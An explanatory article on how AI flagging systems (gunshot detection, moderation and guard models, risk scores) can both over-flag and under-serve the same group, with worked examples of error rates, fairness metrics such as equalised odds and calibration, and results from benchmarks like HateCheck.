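# When AI systems over-flag and under-serve the same group

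## What it means to over-flag and under-serve one group

Software now helps decide which social media posts stay up, which benefit claims are investigated and how well a customer's question is answered. Its mistakes affect some groups more than others, and they can harm a group in two ways. *Over-flagging* means wrongly marking harmless people or messages as harmful, fraudulent or suspect more often in one group than in another. *Under-service* means giving a group worse help, weaker protection or less access than other people with the same need. A *double failure* occurs when both happen to the same group. Researchers have documented each problem many times, but it is much less clear how often they have shown the two together, or whether a system that passes one fairness test can still fail a group in both ways at once.

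Gunshot detection in Chicago looks like an example. ShotSpotter is a commercial network of street microphones whose machine-learning software tries to recognise gunfire and locate it, so that police can go to the spot. The advocacy group S.T.O.P., in *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gunshot Detection Technology*, reports that the sensors sit disproportionately in Black and Latinx neighborhoods and that more than 90 percent of the resulting police deployments appear to be useless. Meanwhile Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used the system's rollout across Chicago's police districts to see what happened to ordinary 911 emergency calls. Dispatchers sent officers to those calls 23 percent more slowly, and officers reached the scene 13 percent later. The explanation is simple enough: an officer checking an alert is not answering a call. (Those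 figures are from the August 2024 draft. The *Journal of Human Resources* published the article, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), online in July 2026.)

Together, the false alarms and slow responses suggest that the same neighborhoods get police they did not need and wait longer for police they asked for. We can only infer that both problems affect the same residents, because the evidence comes from separate sources, one of them a campaigning group. However, the National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* reports faster police responses to gunfire and no increase in enforcement compared with 911 calls. If so, some of the time lost on ordinary calls may have gone to helping gunshot victims sooner, possibly on the same streets.

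### Four outcomes

Any system that flags cases can produce four outcomes.

| | Flag warranted | Flag not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the case** | Correct flag (true positive) | False flag (false positive) |
| **System does not flag it** | Miss (false negative) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Suppose a moderation model screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive and 900 harmless. It flags 90 of the harmless ones and lets 30 of the abusive ones through. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10 percent. The *miss rate*, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of cases needing action that the system fails to flag, here 30 out of 100, or 30 percent. (The true-positive rate is one minus the miss rate, so 70 percent.)

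The share of flags that were wrong is a different measure from either error rate. Here it is 56 percent, because 90 of the model's 160 flags were mistakes. This share depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of a group's cases that truly need flagging. If both error rates stayed the same but only 10 of the 1,000 messages were abusive, the model would raise 99 false flags and 7 correct ones, so 93 percent of its flags would be wrong. S.T.O.P.'s 90 percent is a similar figure, calculated as a share of deployments. It could reflect bad detection, a place where gunfire is rare, or shootings that left nothing for police to find. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) attributes an "extremely high false positive rate" to ShotSpotter, which may refer to the share of alerts that were wrong or the share of harmless sounds that triggered alerts.

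Most classifiers produce a score, and someone picks a *threshold* above which the system flags a case. Lowering the threshold adds false flags but reduces misses, which should protect a group better. A group can do worse than another on both errors only if the scores separate its harmful cases from its harmless ones less well, at least in some range. ROC curves, which plot the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged at every threshold, can show this.

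A developer can therefore also make one error rate equal across groups by moving thresholds, yet leave the other as unequal as before. *Single-metric tuning* means adjusting a system until one chosen fairness measure is equal, or nearly equal, across groups. *Levelling down* means the measure becomes equal only because the better-served group now does worse.

### One classifier, a filter with an assistant, or linked systems

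What a researcher has to measure depends on where the two errors come from. In the simplest case, a single classifier makes both. A platform's moderation model might flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, and also let through threats against Black users. Because both mistakes come from the same score, a researcher can detect them with a single well-labelled dataset of messages.

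A chatbot is usually more than one model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes it as a foundation model combined with instructions, fine-tuning examples and other scaffolding, such as content moderation tools. One of these tools is a *guard model*, a filter that screens messages to or from the assistant for harmful content. The filter can block too much for one group while the assistant also gives that group worse answers, and fixing the filter does not improve the answers.

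Harvey and colleagues give a small example of a worse answer to a question in African American English. On a jacket's product page, they asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, "is this jacket machine washable?", and it identified the fabric and the care instructions. When they asked "this here jacket machine washable?", a version they had generated with dialect software, it sent links to different jackets. Rufus did not appear to flag the question, so an audit of false flags alone would have missed this failure.

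The two errors may still share a cause. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers' filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities from training data, which can leave a model less able to understand their dialects. The errors can also occur together when a guard model wrongly blocks a question, because the user is falsely flagged and gets no answer. Harvey and colleagues also note that a refusal is a bad sign in a customer service bot but possibly a good one in a tutor told not to give answers away.

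In the linked-systems arrangement, the output of one system changes what another delivers, as when a fraud score feeds a payment service or a gunshot detector feeds a dispatch queue. An analyst studying such systems risks counting one error twice. If a false fraud flag automatically stops a claimant's money, "wrongly flagged" and "wrongly unpaid" are the same error. A second failure needs its own evidence, for instance that members of the group whom the score never flagged also wait longer or receive less than their due. The Chicago case is better evidence of two failures, since a slow response to a 911 call is a separate event from the false alert that took the officer away.

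The effect of a miss also depends on what the system is for. A moderation model that misses a threat leaves the threatened person unprotected, whereas a fraud score that misses a fraudster lets the fraudster get paid. A high miss rate among one group of claimants is therefore leniency towards that group. Under-service in a benefits system shows up instead in delays, wrongful refusals and people who never get through to an official.

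### Authors and targets

Even in content moderation, the two errors hurt people in different roles. A false flag hurts the post's author, while a miss hurts whoever the post attacks. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) draws the general distinction between groups that produce data, such as users who type queries into a search engine, and groups that are its subjects, such as people whose faces a recognition system scans.

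Many studies measure false flags by who wrote a post and misses by whom a post attacks. One team sorts harmless tweets by the writer's dialect and compares false flags, while another sorts hateful posts by the group under attack and compares misses. Even if both results look bad for Black users, they don't show that the same people face both errors. The two collections may have no people in common, and "Black" refers to a way of writing in the first and to the target of an insult in the second.

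Systems can wrongly flag text that mentions a group or text written by its members. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, cite one study in which false flags rose when a text mentioned certain demographic groups, and another in which they rose with markers of African American English (AAE). Someone can write about a group without belonging to it, so the two findings may concern different people. Sometimes, though, the writer belongs to the group being discussed. Kiritchenko and colleagues also mention Black activists who reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism, and in such a case moderation silences the person it was supposed to protect.

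### Over-policed and under-protected

The idea that a community can get too much and too little of an institution at the same time comes from the study of policing and is older than any of these AI systems. Randall Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, discussed both problems in *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997). In their review, *Confronting Unequal Protection of the Law*, Subin and Meltsner (1998) single out two adjacent chapters of history. "Unequal Protection" covers the American legal system's failure to punish crimes against Black people, and "Unequal Enforcement" covers its failure to protect the rights of Black people accused of crimes.

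In an earlier essay, *The State, Criminal Law, and Racial Discrimination*, Kennedy held that the main problem facing Black communities was the state's failure to protect them, and that charges of racist oppression in criminal justice were often "overblown". According to the Wilson Quarterly's review, *Color-Blind Justise?*, he also argued that when police treat race as grounds for suspicion, law-abiding residents stop cooperating with them, out of resentment or fear of becoming suspects themselves, and the neighborhood ends up with less protection.

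Later researchers measured each half. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, mapped the movements of more than ten thousand officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent considerably more time in Black neighborhoods, even after the researchers controlled for density, socioeconomics and crime-driven demand for policing. Campedelli (2024) studied protection in *Homicides involving Black victims are less likely to be cleared*, matching American homicides from 1991 to 2020 on the victim's age and sex, the investigating agency, whether that agency had another homicide in the same month, and several other features. Police were 3.4 to 4.8 percent less likely to clear a case (roughly, to solve it) when the victim was Black. Both measurements are solid, but they cover different things, neighborhoods in the first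 study and victims in the second.

*The State from Below* (Prowse, Weaver and Meares, 2019) comes closer to showing both failures in the same people. The researchers placed shipping containers with life-size video links in heavily policed areas so that strangers in different cities could talk to each other about the police, and analysed more than 800 conversations from 12 neighborhoods in five cities. The same participants described officers who were everywhere for minor matters, such as the sale of loose cigarettes, but absent when there was serious harm. *The State from Below* calls this "distorted responsiveness". The evidence is testimony, mostly from people who wandered in out of curiosity or had heard about the project, so it cannot be used to calculate error rates.

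In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) measured protection and petty enforcement together. Across 242 US cities between 1981 and 2018, each extra officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides, and the benefit per head was about twice as large for Black residents as for white ones. Each extra officer also made 7 to 22 more arrests for low-level offences. For liquor violations and drug possession, the increase per head was 2.5 to 3 times larger for Black civilians. Black residents therefore got more protection and more petty arrests, which is the kind of trade-off a threshold produces rather than a double failure. The University of Oregon's *Study finds largely Black cities are over- or under-policed*, an account of an earlier version of the research, describes something closer to a double failure in the cities with the largest Black populations,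 where hiring police raised low-level arrests without equal gains in safety. The main estimates in the 2022 article pool all the cities.

Research on abusive language has tended to treat over-flagging as a fairness problem and under-serving as a safety problem. The survey by Kiritchenko and colleagues, which arranges the field under eight ethical principles, illustrates this split. Under fairness, they call for equal performance on texts "about or written by different demographics", and their opening examples are false flags. Under safety, they weigh both errors, because a false flag threatens free speech and a miss leaves hurtful behaviour unaddressed, but they do so for users in general rather than for each group. Under another principle, the promotion of human values, they note that Facebook's hate speech detection worked in only 40 languages in 2019, which left whole populations unprotected.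 Some of the fairness studies in the survey did compare misses across groups, but someone who reads only the fairness literature or only the safety literature can easily learn about only one of the two problems.

### What would count as proof

Proving that a system both over-flags and under-serves a group requires measuring both failures for that group, each against a stated comparison group. The choice of comparison matters. Campedelli cites a Washington Post count in which police made arrests in 63 percent of homicides with white victims and 46 percent of those with Black victims, a far wider gap than the one he found after matching similar cases. The two analyses cover different cities and years, but a reader would still want to know which comparison a headline was based on. Likewise, a study comparing false flags on AAE and "standard" American English is hard to combine with one comparing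 how often anti-Black and anti-Muslim abuse is missed.

Evidence about the same individuals is better still, because group averages don't show how many people experience both failures. Suppose that in some month a filter wrongly blocks 10 percent of a dialect's speakers, and an assistant gives wrong answers to 20 percent of them. With those same averages, 2 percent of speakers experience both failures if the two are independent, but 10 percent do if everyone the filter wrongly blocks also gets a wrong answer.

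Bommasani and colleagues offer a measure of the difference. For two systems it is

H = P(both systems fail a person) ÷ [P(the first fails) × P(the second fails)].

A value of 1 means the overlap is what chance would produce. In the example, full overlap gives 0.10 ÷ 0.02, or 5. The measure was devised with job applicants in mind, whom every employer's screening software might reject, but its definition allows the systems to do different tasks. In experiments with systems trained on shared data, failures generally clustered more on individuals than on groups, so group averages can understate how concentrated the harm is.

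A single classifier fails the same person in both ways when it flags their harmless posts and misses abuse sent to them. The two errors must involve different messages, since one message cannot be both a false flag and a miss. Few outsiders have records of both errors for the same person, and Bommasani and colleagues use group measures instead, partly because privacy often makes individual data unavailable.

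A high H is also not enough by itself. If a fraud score wrongly flags 10 percent of claimants, and those claimants and nobody else lose their payments, H is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10), or 10. H is this high because a single error is counted twice, once as a wrongful flag and once as a lost payment.

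## Theory: when both errors fall on one group, and which fairness metrics miss it

Most fairness theory uses group error rates rather than individual records. When a system makes more false flags and more misses in one group than in another, the score works less well for that group. ROC curves show why changing the threshold cannot fix this.

### Why no threshold fixes both errors

Each point on a ROC curve shows the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) and the true-positive rate (vertical axis) at one threshold. At the strictest threshold the system flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the system flags more cases, both harmless ones and ones that need a flag, until it flags everything and the curve reaches the top right corner. A score no better than chance follows the diagonal, and a good one bends towards the top left. The area under the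 curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case needing a flag scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) draws a separate curve for each group, which lets readers compare the groups at every threshold.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people on a platform, and 500 people in each group harass others and need flagging. (Half is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.) Suppose also that people mostly harass members of their own group, so a miss leaves that group less protected. In group A, the system has a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a true-positive rate of 80 percent, so it wrongly flags 50 harmless people, catches 400 harassers and misses 100. In group B, the rates are 20 and 70 percent, so it wrongly flags 100 harmless people, catches 350 harassers and misses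 150. On these assumptions, the system wrongly flags more people in group B and also protects the group less.

No change to B's threshold alone can bring B level with A on both rates, and the proof takes two lines:

- Raising B's threshold can only remove flags, so as B's false-positive rate falls to A's, its true-positive rate stays put or drops further behind.
- Lowering B's threshold can only add flags, so as B's true-positive rate rises to A's, its false-positive rate stays put or gets worse.

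The proof holds for any distribution of scores. B's curve also runs below A's at every false-positive rate from 10 to 20 percent, because A's true-positive rate is at least 80 percent there and B's is at most 70 percent. The curves could still cross outside that range.

Estimating the damage from a threshold change requires a model of the scores. A common model assumes that harmless people's scores follow a bell curve and harassers' scores follow another of the same width, shifted upwards. A's rates then imply a shift of 2.12 standard deviations, and B's a shift of only 1.37. Raising B's threshold until its false-positive rate is 10 percent, like A's, increases B's misses from 150 to about 233. Lowering it until B's true-positive rate is 80 percent increases B's false flags from 100 to 150.

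Either change would let the developer report a gap of zero on the chosen metric. The first raises B's total errors from 250 to 283, and the second leaves them at 250. Tuning to a single metric can therefore hide a double failure and also make one of the two types of error more common.

### The more familiar trade-off

Most public argument about unfair algorithms has been about a different pattern, in which one group has more false flags but fewer misses. Suppose the example also includes a group C, again with 500 harassers in 1,000 people, that has a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a true-positive rate of 90 percent. C has twice as many false flags as A but half as many misses. Under the bell-curve model, C's scores are exactly as good as A's, and the only difference is that C has a lower threshold. Raising C's threshold would give it the same two rates as A.

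The best-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high risk. But among those who did reoffend, Black people were only about half as likely as white people to be rated low risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

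Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. If p is a group's base rate, and precision is the share of flags that are correct, then

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate).

For group A this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 0.10, which matches its false-positive rate. The identity means that if two groups have equal precision but different base rates, their false-positive rates and miss rates cannot both be equal. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. At any threshold where COMPAS was equally precise for both groups, at least one of its error rates therefore had to differ between them.

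By the same identity, if two groups have equal base rates and equal precision, their false-positive rates are the same multiple of their true-positive rates. The group with more false flags must then have fewer misses, which is a trade-off. So when base rates are equal, a group with a double failure must have lower precision. In the example, precision is 89 percent for A and 78 percent for B.

That protection disappears when base rates differ. If about 70 percent of B needed flagging instead of 50 percent, B's precision would rise to 89 percent and match A's, even though both of B's error rates were as bad as before. The company defended COMPAS by arguing that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable, but that would not by itself rule out a double failure.

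When a group has a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of the other, both differences can harm it. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Under that policy, the higher false-positive rate leads to longer sentences on average for Black defendants who don't reoffend, and the lower miss rate does the same for those who do.

### Equalising both rates by making A worse

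A developer could try to avoid the problem by requiring both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate to match across groups, which Hardt and colleagues call *equalised odds*. Setting a separate threshold for each group can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves meet, and the curves may meet only at the two ends, where the system flags everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues therefore add randomness. By choosing randomly between two thresholds, or overriding some decisions at random, a developer can reach points below a group's curve as well as on it.

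Under the bell-curve model, B's ROC curve lies below A's everywhere, so the only way to equalise the odds is to make the system less accurate for A. One way to do this is to cancel 71 of A's 450 flags at random and flag 71 randomly chosen people in A whom the system had passed. A then has about 100 false flags and 150 misses, the same as B. The equalised-odds gap is zero, but nobody in B is better off and A has 100 more errors than before. This is a pure case of levelling down, and later trials of fairness tuning let us check how often it happens in practice.

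Hardt and colleagues write that equalised odds must classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". They tested the idea on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white borrowers. A lender using equalised odds kept 80.2 percent of the maximum possible profit, compared with 92.8 percent if it equalised only the share of reliable borrowers who got loans. Equalised odds also made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers in every group to get a loan.

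The argument in favour is that a lender that loses money whenever its scores work badly for a minority has a reason to collect better data about that minority. The paper recommends randomised corrections only when better data and features are no longer an option. This argument is reasonable for lending, where the lender bears much of the loss. It is weaker for the platform in the example, because A's extra 100 errors mostly hurt A's users, and a platform that doesn't lose those users has little reason to improve the score.

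### Calibrated scores can fail a group twice

*Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. Of the people who get a score of 70 percent, 70 percent should need flagging, whether they belong to A or B. Meeting this requirement does not prevent a double failure.

In the original example, the thresholds correspond to a 61 percent chance of being a harasser in A and a 55 percent chance in B, so a stricter standard could explain part of B's extra false flags. Converting the same two sets of scores into calibrated probabilities and flagging everyone above 50 percent removes that explanation, because each score is then correct on average and one threshold applies to everyone. The false-positive rate and the miss rate are then both about 14 percent in A (72 false flags and 72 misses) and both about 25 percent in B (124 of each).

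Calibration ensures that scores match how often the outcome occurs, but not that they separate people well. B's probabilities are closer to 50 percent than A's, so the system misclassifies more members of B. A system could remain perfectly calibrated while giving every member of B a score of exactly 50 percent, which would not distinguish between them at all.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that deliberately discriminates using calibrated scores. Black applicants live in areas with relatively high default rates, but within each area Black and white applicants default equally often. The bank scores people by area alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both races, yet it can turn away nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have repaid. This resembles redlining, the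 illegal practice of refusing loans by neighborhood. A designer who carelessly leaves out useful information could produce the same result.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error requirement, such as equal miss rates across groups. Even then, any algorithm that satisfies both does no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions.

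### What each metric detects

Developers have a lot of freedom to choose what to measure. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, but doesn't specify how to measure it. That leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and, in the end, the interpretation of anti-discrimination law.

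*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the system to flag an equal share of each group. An auditor needs only the decisions to check it. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that practitioners and legal frameworks use it widely where nobody has true labels to check decisions against, and argues that this practice should be improved. The system in the example flags 450 people in A and 450 in B, so it passes. Hardt and colleagues warn of the same flaw in lending, where a bank can pass by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen unintentionally when the bank has little training data on one group.

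Averages can hide the problem even when true labels exist. AIF360, short for AI Fairness 360, is an IBM toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. Its "average odds difference" subtracts A's false-positive rate from B's, subtracts A's true-positive rate from B's, and averages the two results. The documentation for the function states that "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds." For A and B the calculation is

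[(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.80)] ÷ 2 = 0.

The two gaps cancel because the formula adds them, even though a higher false-positive rate is bad for B and a higher true-positive rate is good for it. Relabelling the outcomes so that "not flagged" counts as positive still gives zero. The metric is known well enough to have its own entry in a catalogue of assurance techniques. That entry, the Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference*, directs readers to the IBM documentation.

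AIF360 also has a function called "average odds error", which takes absolute values before averaging and would give 0.10 for A and B. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for the investment firm's own fairness library, defines the similarly named "Average Odds" with the sign of the true-positive term reversed. That version gives 0.10 for the double failure but zero for the trade-off between A and C. Two auditors could therefore both report an average odds gap of zero, one for a double failure and the other for a trade-off.

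The table shows how the common metrics perform on the example. The AUC figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the gaps compare B or C with A.

| Metric | A | B (double failure) | C (trade-off) | Does it detect B's double failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (share flagged) | 45% | 45% | 55% | No |
| Equal opportunity (true-positive rate) | 80% | 70% | 90% | Only the extra misses |
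| False-positive parity | 10% | 20% | 20% | Only the extra false flags |
| Equalised odds | – | Violated | Violated | Yes, if both gaps are given with their signs |
| Signed average, AIF360 | – | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| Signed average, Fidelity | – | 0.10 | 0 | Yes, but some trade-offs also give a positive value |
| Absolute average, AIF360 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | Shows a gap, but not which pattern |
| Accuracy | 85% | 75% | 85% | Yes here, but unequal base rates can hide it |
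| Precision | 89% | 78% | 82% | Shows a gap here, but unequal base rates can hide it |
| Calibration | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold | No |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.93 | Usually, but crossing curves can hide it |

An audit that reports "equal opportunity" without defining the positive outcome could be about either error. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as equal true-positive rates, where "positive" is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. In a flagging system the positive case is usually the bad one, so the same formula compares how often the system misses cases it should flag. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who treat detention as the positive decision, describe equal opportunity as equal *false*-positive rates.

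Grazioso and colleagues report the largest absolute gap between any two groups instead of an average. This prevents cancellation, but the gap is 0.10 for both B and C, so it can't distinguish a double failure from a trade-off. They also warn that equal accuracy can hide very different kinds of error. Group C, for example, has the same 85 percent accuracy as A but twice the false flags.

Even a correctly calculated false-positive rate can fall when just as many people are wrongly flagged. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences. These defendants pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. The number of people wrongly detained does not change, but the number of harmless defendants grows, so the false-positive rate for Black defendants falls. Similarly, if group B gained 500 people whose posts nobody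 would ever flag, its false-positive rate would drop from 20 to 10 percent, while the same 100 people would still be wrongly flagged.

The safest report gives the gap in false-positive rates and the gap in miss rates separately, with the sign of each and the number of cases behind it. If one group's false-positive rate and miss rate are both 10 points higher than another's, readers can see that both errors fall more heavily on that group, provided the test sets are large enough that the gaps are not sampling error.

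### Harder cases or a worse model?

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to treating error rates as evidence of unfairness. They start from each person's true risk given the available information. The distribution of those risks will usually differ between groups, in both average and spread. If a court detains everyone above the same level of risk, it treats equally risky people equally, but the error rates will still differ between groups. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*, because error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, while fairness concerns the people near it.

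Corbett-Davies and Goel's evidence comes from the COMPAS data. Police rearrested about 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. A model they fitted to the data had a much higher false-positive rate for Black defendants, but it ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants.

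Equalising the false-positive rates would also have had drawbacks. Starting from a common detention threshold of 25 percent risk, the best way to do it was to lower the threshold to 17 percent for white defendants and raise it to 31 percent for Black defendants. White defendants then faced too strict a standard, and Black communities bore more of the risk from people released under too lenient a one. The researchers also tried a worse method, deliberately blurring the risk scores of Black defendants by grouping low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. This equalised the false-positive rates only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A check of false-positive parity alone would have missed this loss of accuracy.

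This is a strong argument against treating a trade-off as proof of bias, but a weaker one against treating a double failure that way. Suppose harmful cases look the same in both groups, harmless cases do too, and only their proportions differ. A common risk threshold then produces more false flags and fewer misses in the group with the higher base rate. Base rates alone would therefore explain group C's errors. For group B to have more of both errors, the score must be worse at separating its harmful cases from its harmless ones, at least near the thresholds in use.

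A narrower objection remains, which is that B's cases may be harder to predict from the available data. In the calibrated version of the example, the system could be making the best possible use of its data and still have error rates of 14 and 25 percent. Hardt and colleagues themselves proved that error rates cannot settle the matter. They constructed two situations in which scores, outcomes and group membership have identical statistics. In one, a loan score combines an applicant's financial activity with a marker of group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, the score is the applicant's wealth, which directly affects repayment. The first score looks like profiling and the second may not, but no test using only those three variables can distinguish the two situations.

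Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a practical reply. Instead of arguing over whether a gap is discriminatory, they split it into parts with different remedies:

gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|.

*Noise* is the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor using the recorded variables. *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the extra error of a model that is too rigid to fit a group's pattern, however much data it gets. *Variance* is the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample, and it is larger when a group contributes few examples. More flexible models reduce bias, more examples reduce variance, and only measuring additional variables reduces noise. The decomposition works separately for false-positive rates and miss rates, so an analyst could apply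 it to each when both errors fall on the same group.

The paper also proves that if noise differs between two groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without new information or extra bias or variance. This explains the random flags in group A, because Chen and colleagues treat randomised corrections as added variance. In the example, the flags make A's decisions less reliable to match B's noise.

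They first tried the method on a census dataset of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45 percent of high-earning women and 39 percent of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40 percent, so variance caused part of it. They estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women but only 16 percent of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded variables explained men's managerial salaries better than women's. A more detailed breakdown of managerial jobs might narrow that gap.

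A second study predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3 and 10.9 percent, so base rates could hardly explain why the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. More training data narrowed some differences between ethnic groups, but among cancer patients the error rate still ranged from 12 to 30 percent depending on the group.

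Neither study shows a double failure. In the income data, the model had more misses for women but fewer false positives, 3 percent against 11 percent for men, and the hospital results combine both errors into one figure. But both studies show that people are often hard to predict because of the dataset, which someone can change. The bank that scores applicants by area has made its creditworthy Black applicants hard to identify by ignoring their incomes. Similarly, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin and for well-behaved data, more accurate classifiers suffer less from infra-marginality, both overall and within each group.

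In a moderation model, a shortage of training messages in African American English would probably appear as variance. Missing context would count as noise, since the same phrase can be a greeting between friends and an insult from a stranger. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Chen and colleagues note that noise and bias are hard to estimate when a model uses many variables, as any language model does. Their analysis also doesn't cover biased labels. If annotators wrongly mark a dialect as abusive, training on more of their labels will make the model reproduce that mistake more precisely.

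### From groups to persons

An audit can find both failures in one group without showing how many people suffered both. If a filter wrongly flags 20 percent of the group and an assistant serves 30 percent of the group badly, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. Some overlap is certain only when the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so group figures alone seldom prove that anyone has suffered both.

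In the worked example, the metric table can't be used to work out the overlap that matters, which is how many of the 100 people in B whom the system wrongly flagged were also victims of the 150 harassers it missed.

A group version of the overlap measure H does not solve this. Bommasani and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the failure rates within each group, averaging the results across groups, and dividing by the product of the overall rates. If 10 percent of one group are wrongly flagged and 10 percent are badly served, and the rates in a second group of equal size are 20 and 30 percent, the group H is 0.035 ÷ 0.03, or about 1.17. It is the same whether everyone wrongly flagged in the second group is also badly served or no one is.

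The researchers tested whether shared training data makes systems fail the same people. In one experiment, three classifiers used census data to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained all three either on the same sample of people or on separate samples from the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing a sample generally, though not always, increased the number of people whom every classifier failed. In a German credit dataset, the two arrangements had almost identical error rates, so comparing accuracy would have shown almost no difference between them.

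Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues found that image classifiers built on the same model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what they had expected. Among the classifiers that shared a model, failures fell on the same people more often when developers left the shared part unchanged than when they retrained it for each task. A guard model and an assistant built on the same foundation model might therefore fail the same users, but this needs to be checked.

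*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined the same question in systems already in use. In several settings, it found people whom every system failed. Improving individual models mostly did not reduce these shared failures. Some cases may be hard for anyone, so the researchers compared the models' failures on skin images that two dermatologists both diagnosed correctly, both got wrong, or disagreed about. Human error explained some of the shared failures but not all of them. As in the earlier experiments, the failures were wrong predictions, and the researchers did not examine whether people wrongly flagged by one system were poorly served by another.

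## Tests of moderation and guard models on labelled messages

The most direct way to look for a double failure is to run a moderation or guard model on messages whose correct labels people have already agreed on. Researchers then count the harmless messages the model flags and the harmful ones it misses, separately for each language, dialect or group mentioned.

Test results are hard to interpret without good labels. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran an open toxicity model, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. Ghimire calculated false-positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so any abusive tweet that the model caught counted as a false flag. Some of the gap is probably bias, but we can't tell how much from these data. We also can't measure misses,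 because no tweet is labelled harmful.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote the 3,728 short English messages in *HateCheck* (2020) to expose specific weaknesses in hate speech detectors. They chose the weaknesses by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful statement to criticise it.

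The messages form 29 tests. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless messages that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants". A model that relies mainly on suspicious words will get many of these contrasts wrong. The researchers kept a message only if at least four of five trained annotators agreed with its intended label.

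HateCheck tested two research models and two commercial ones, SiftNinja and Perspective, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective caught every direct threat but allowed only 16 percent of the messages that quoted hate to denounce it. SiftNinja allowed 80 percent of those denunciations but caught less than 5 percent of the threats.

The results for slurs look more like a double failure. SiftNinja flagged 50 percent of the messages that used a slur as an attack, but about 82 percent of those in which speakers used a reclaimed slur. Perspective flagged 66 and 72 percent respectively, and the two research models also flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Missing attacks and flagging reclaimed slurs plausibly hurt the same people, because those who reclaim a slur usually belong to the group it insults. The comparison is rough, though, because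 there are only 81 reclaimed-slur messages and the two sets may contain different slurs.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages. It left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents, so this comparison is available only in English.

### Five systems in eleven languages

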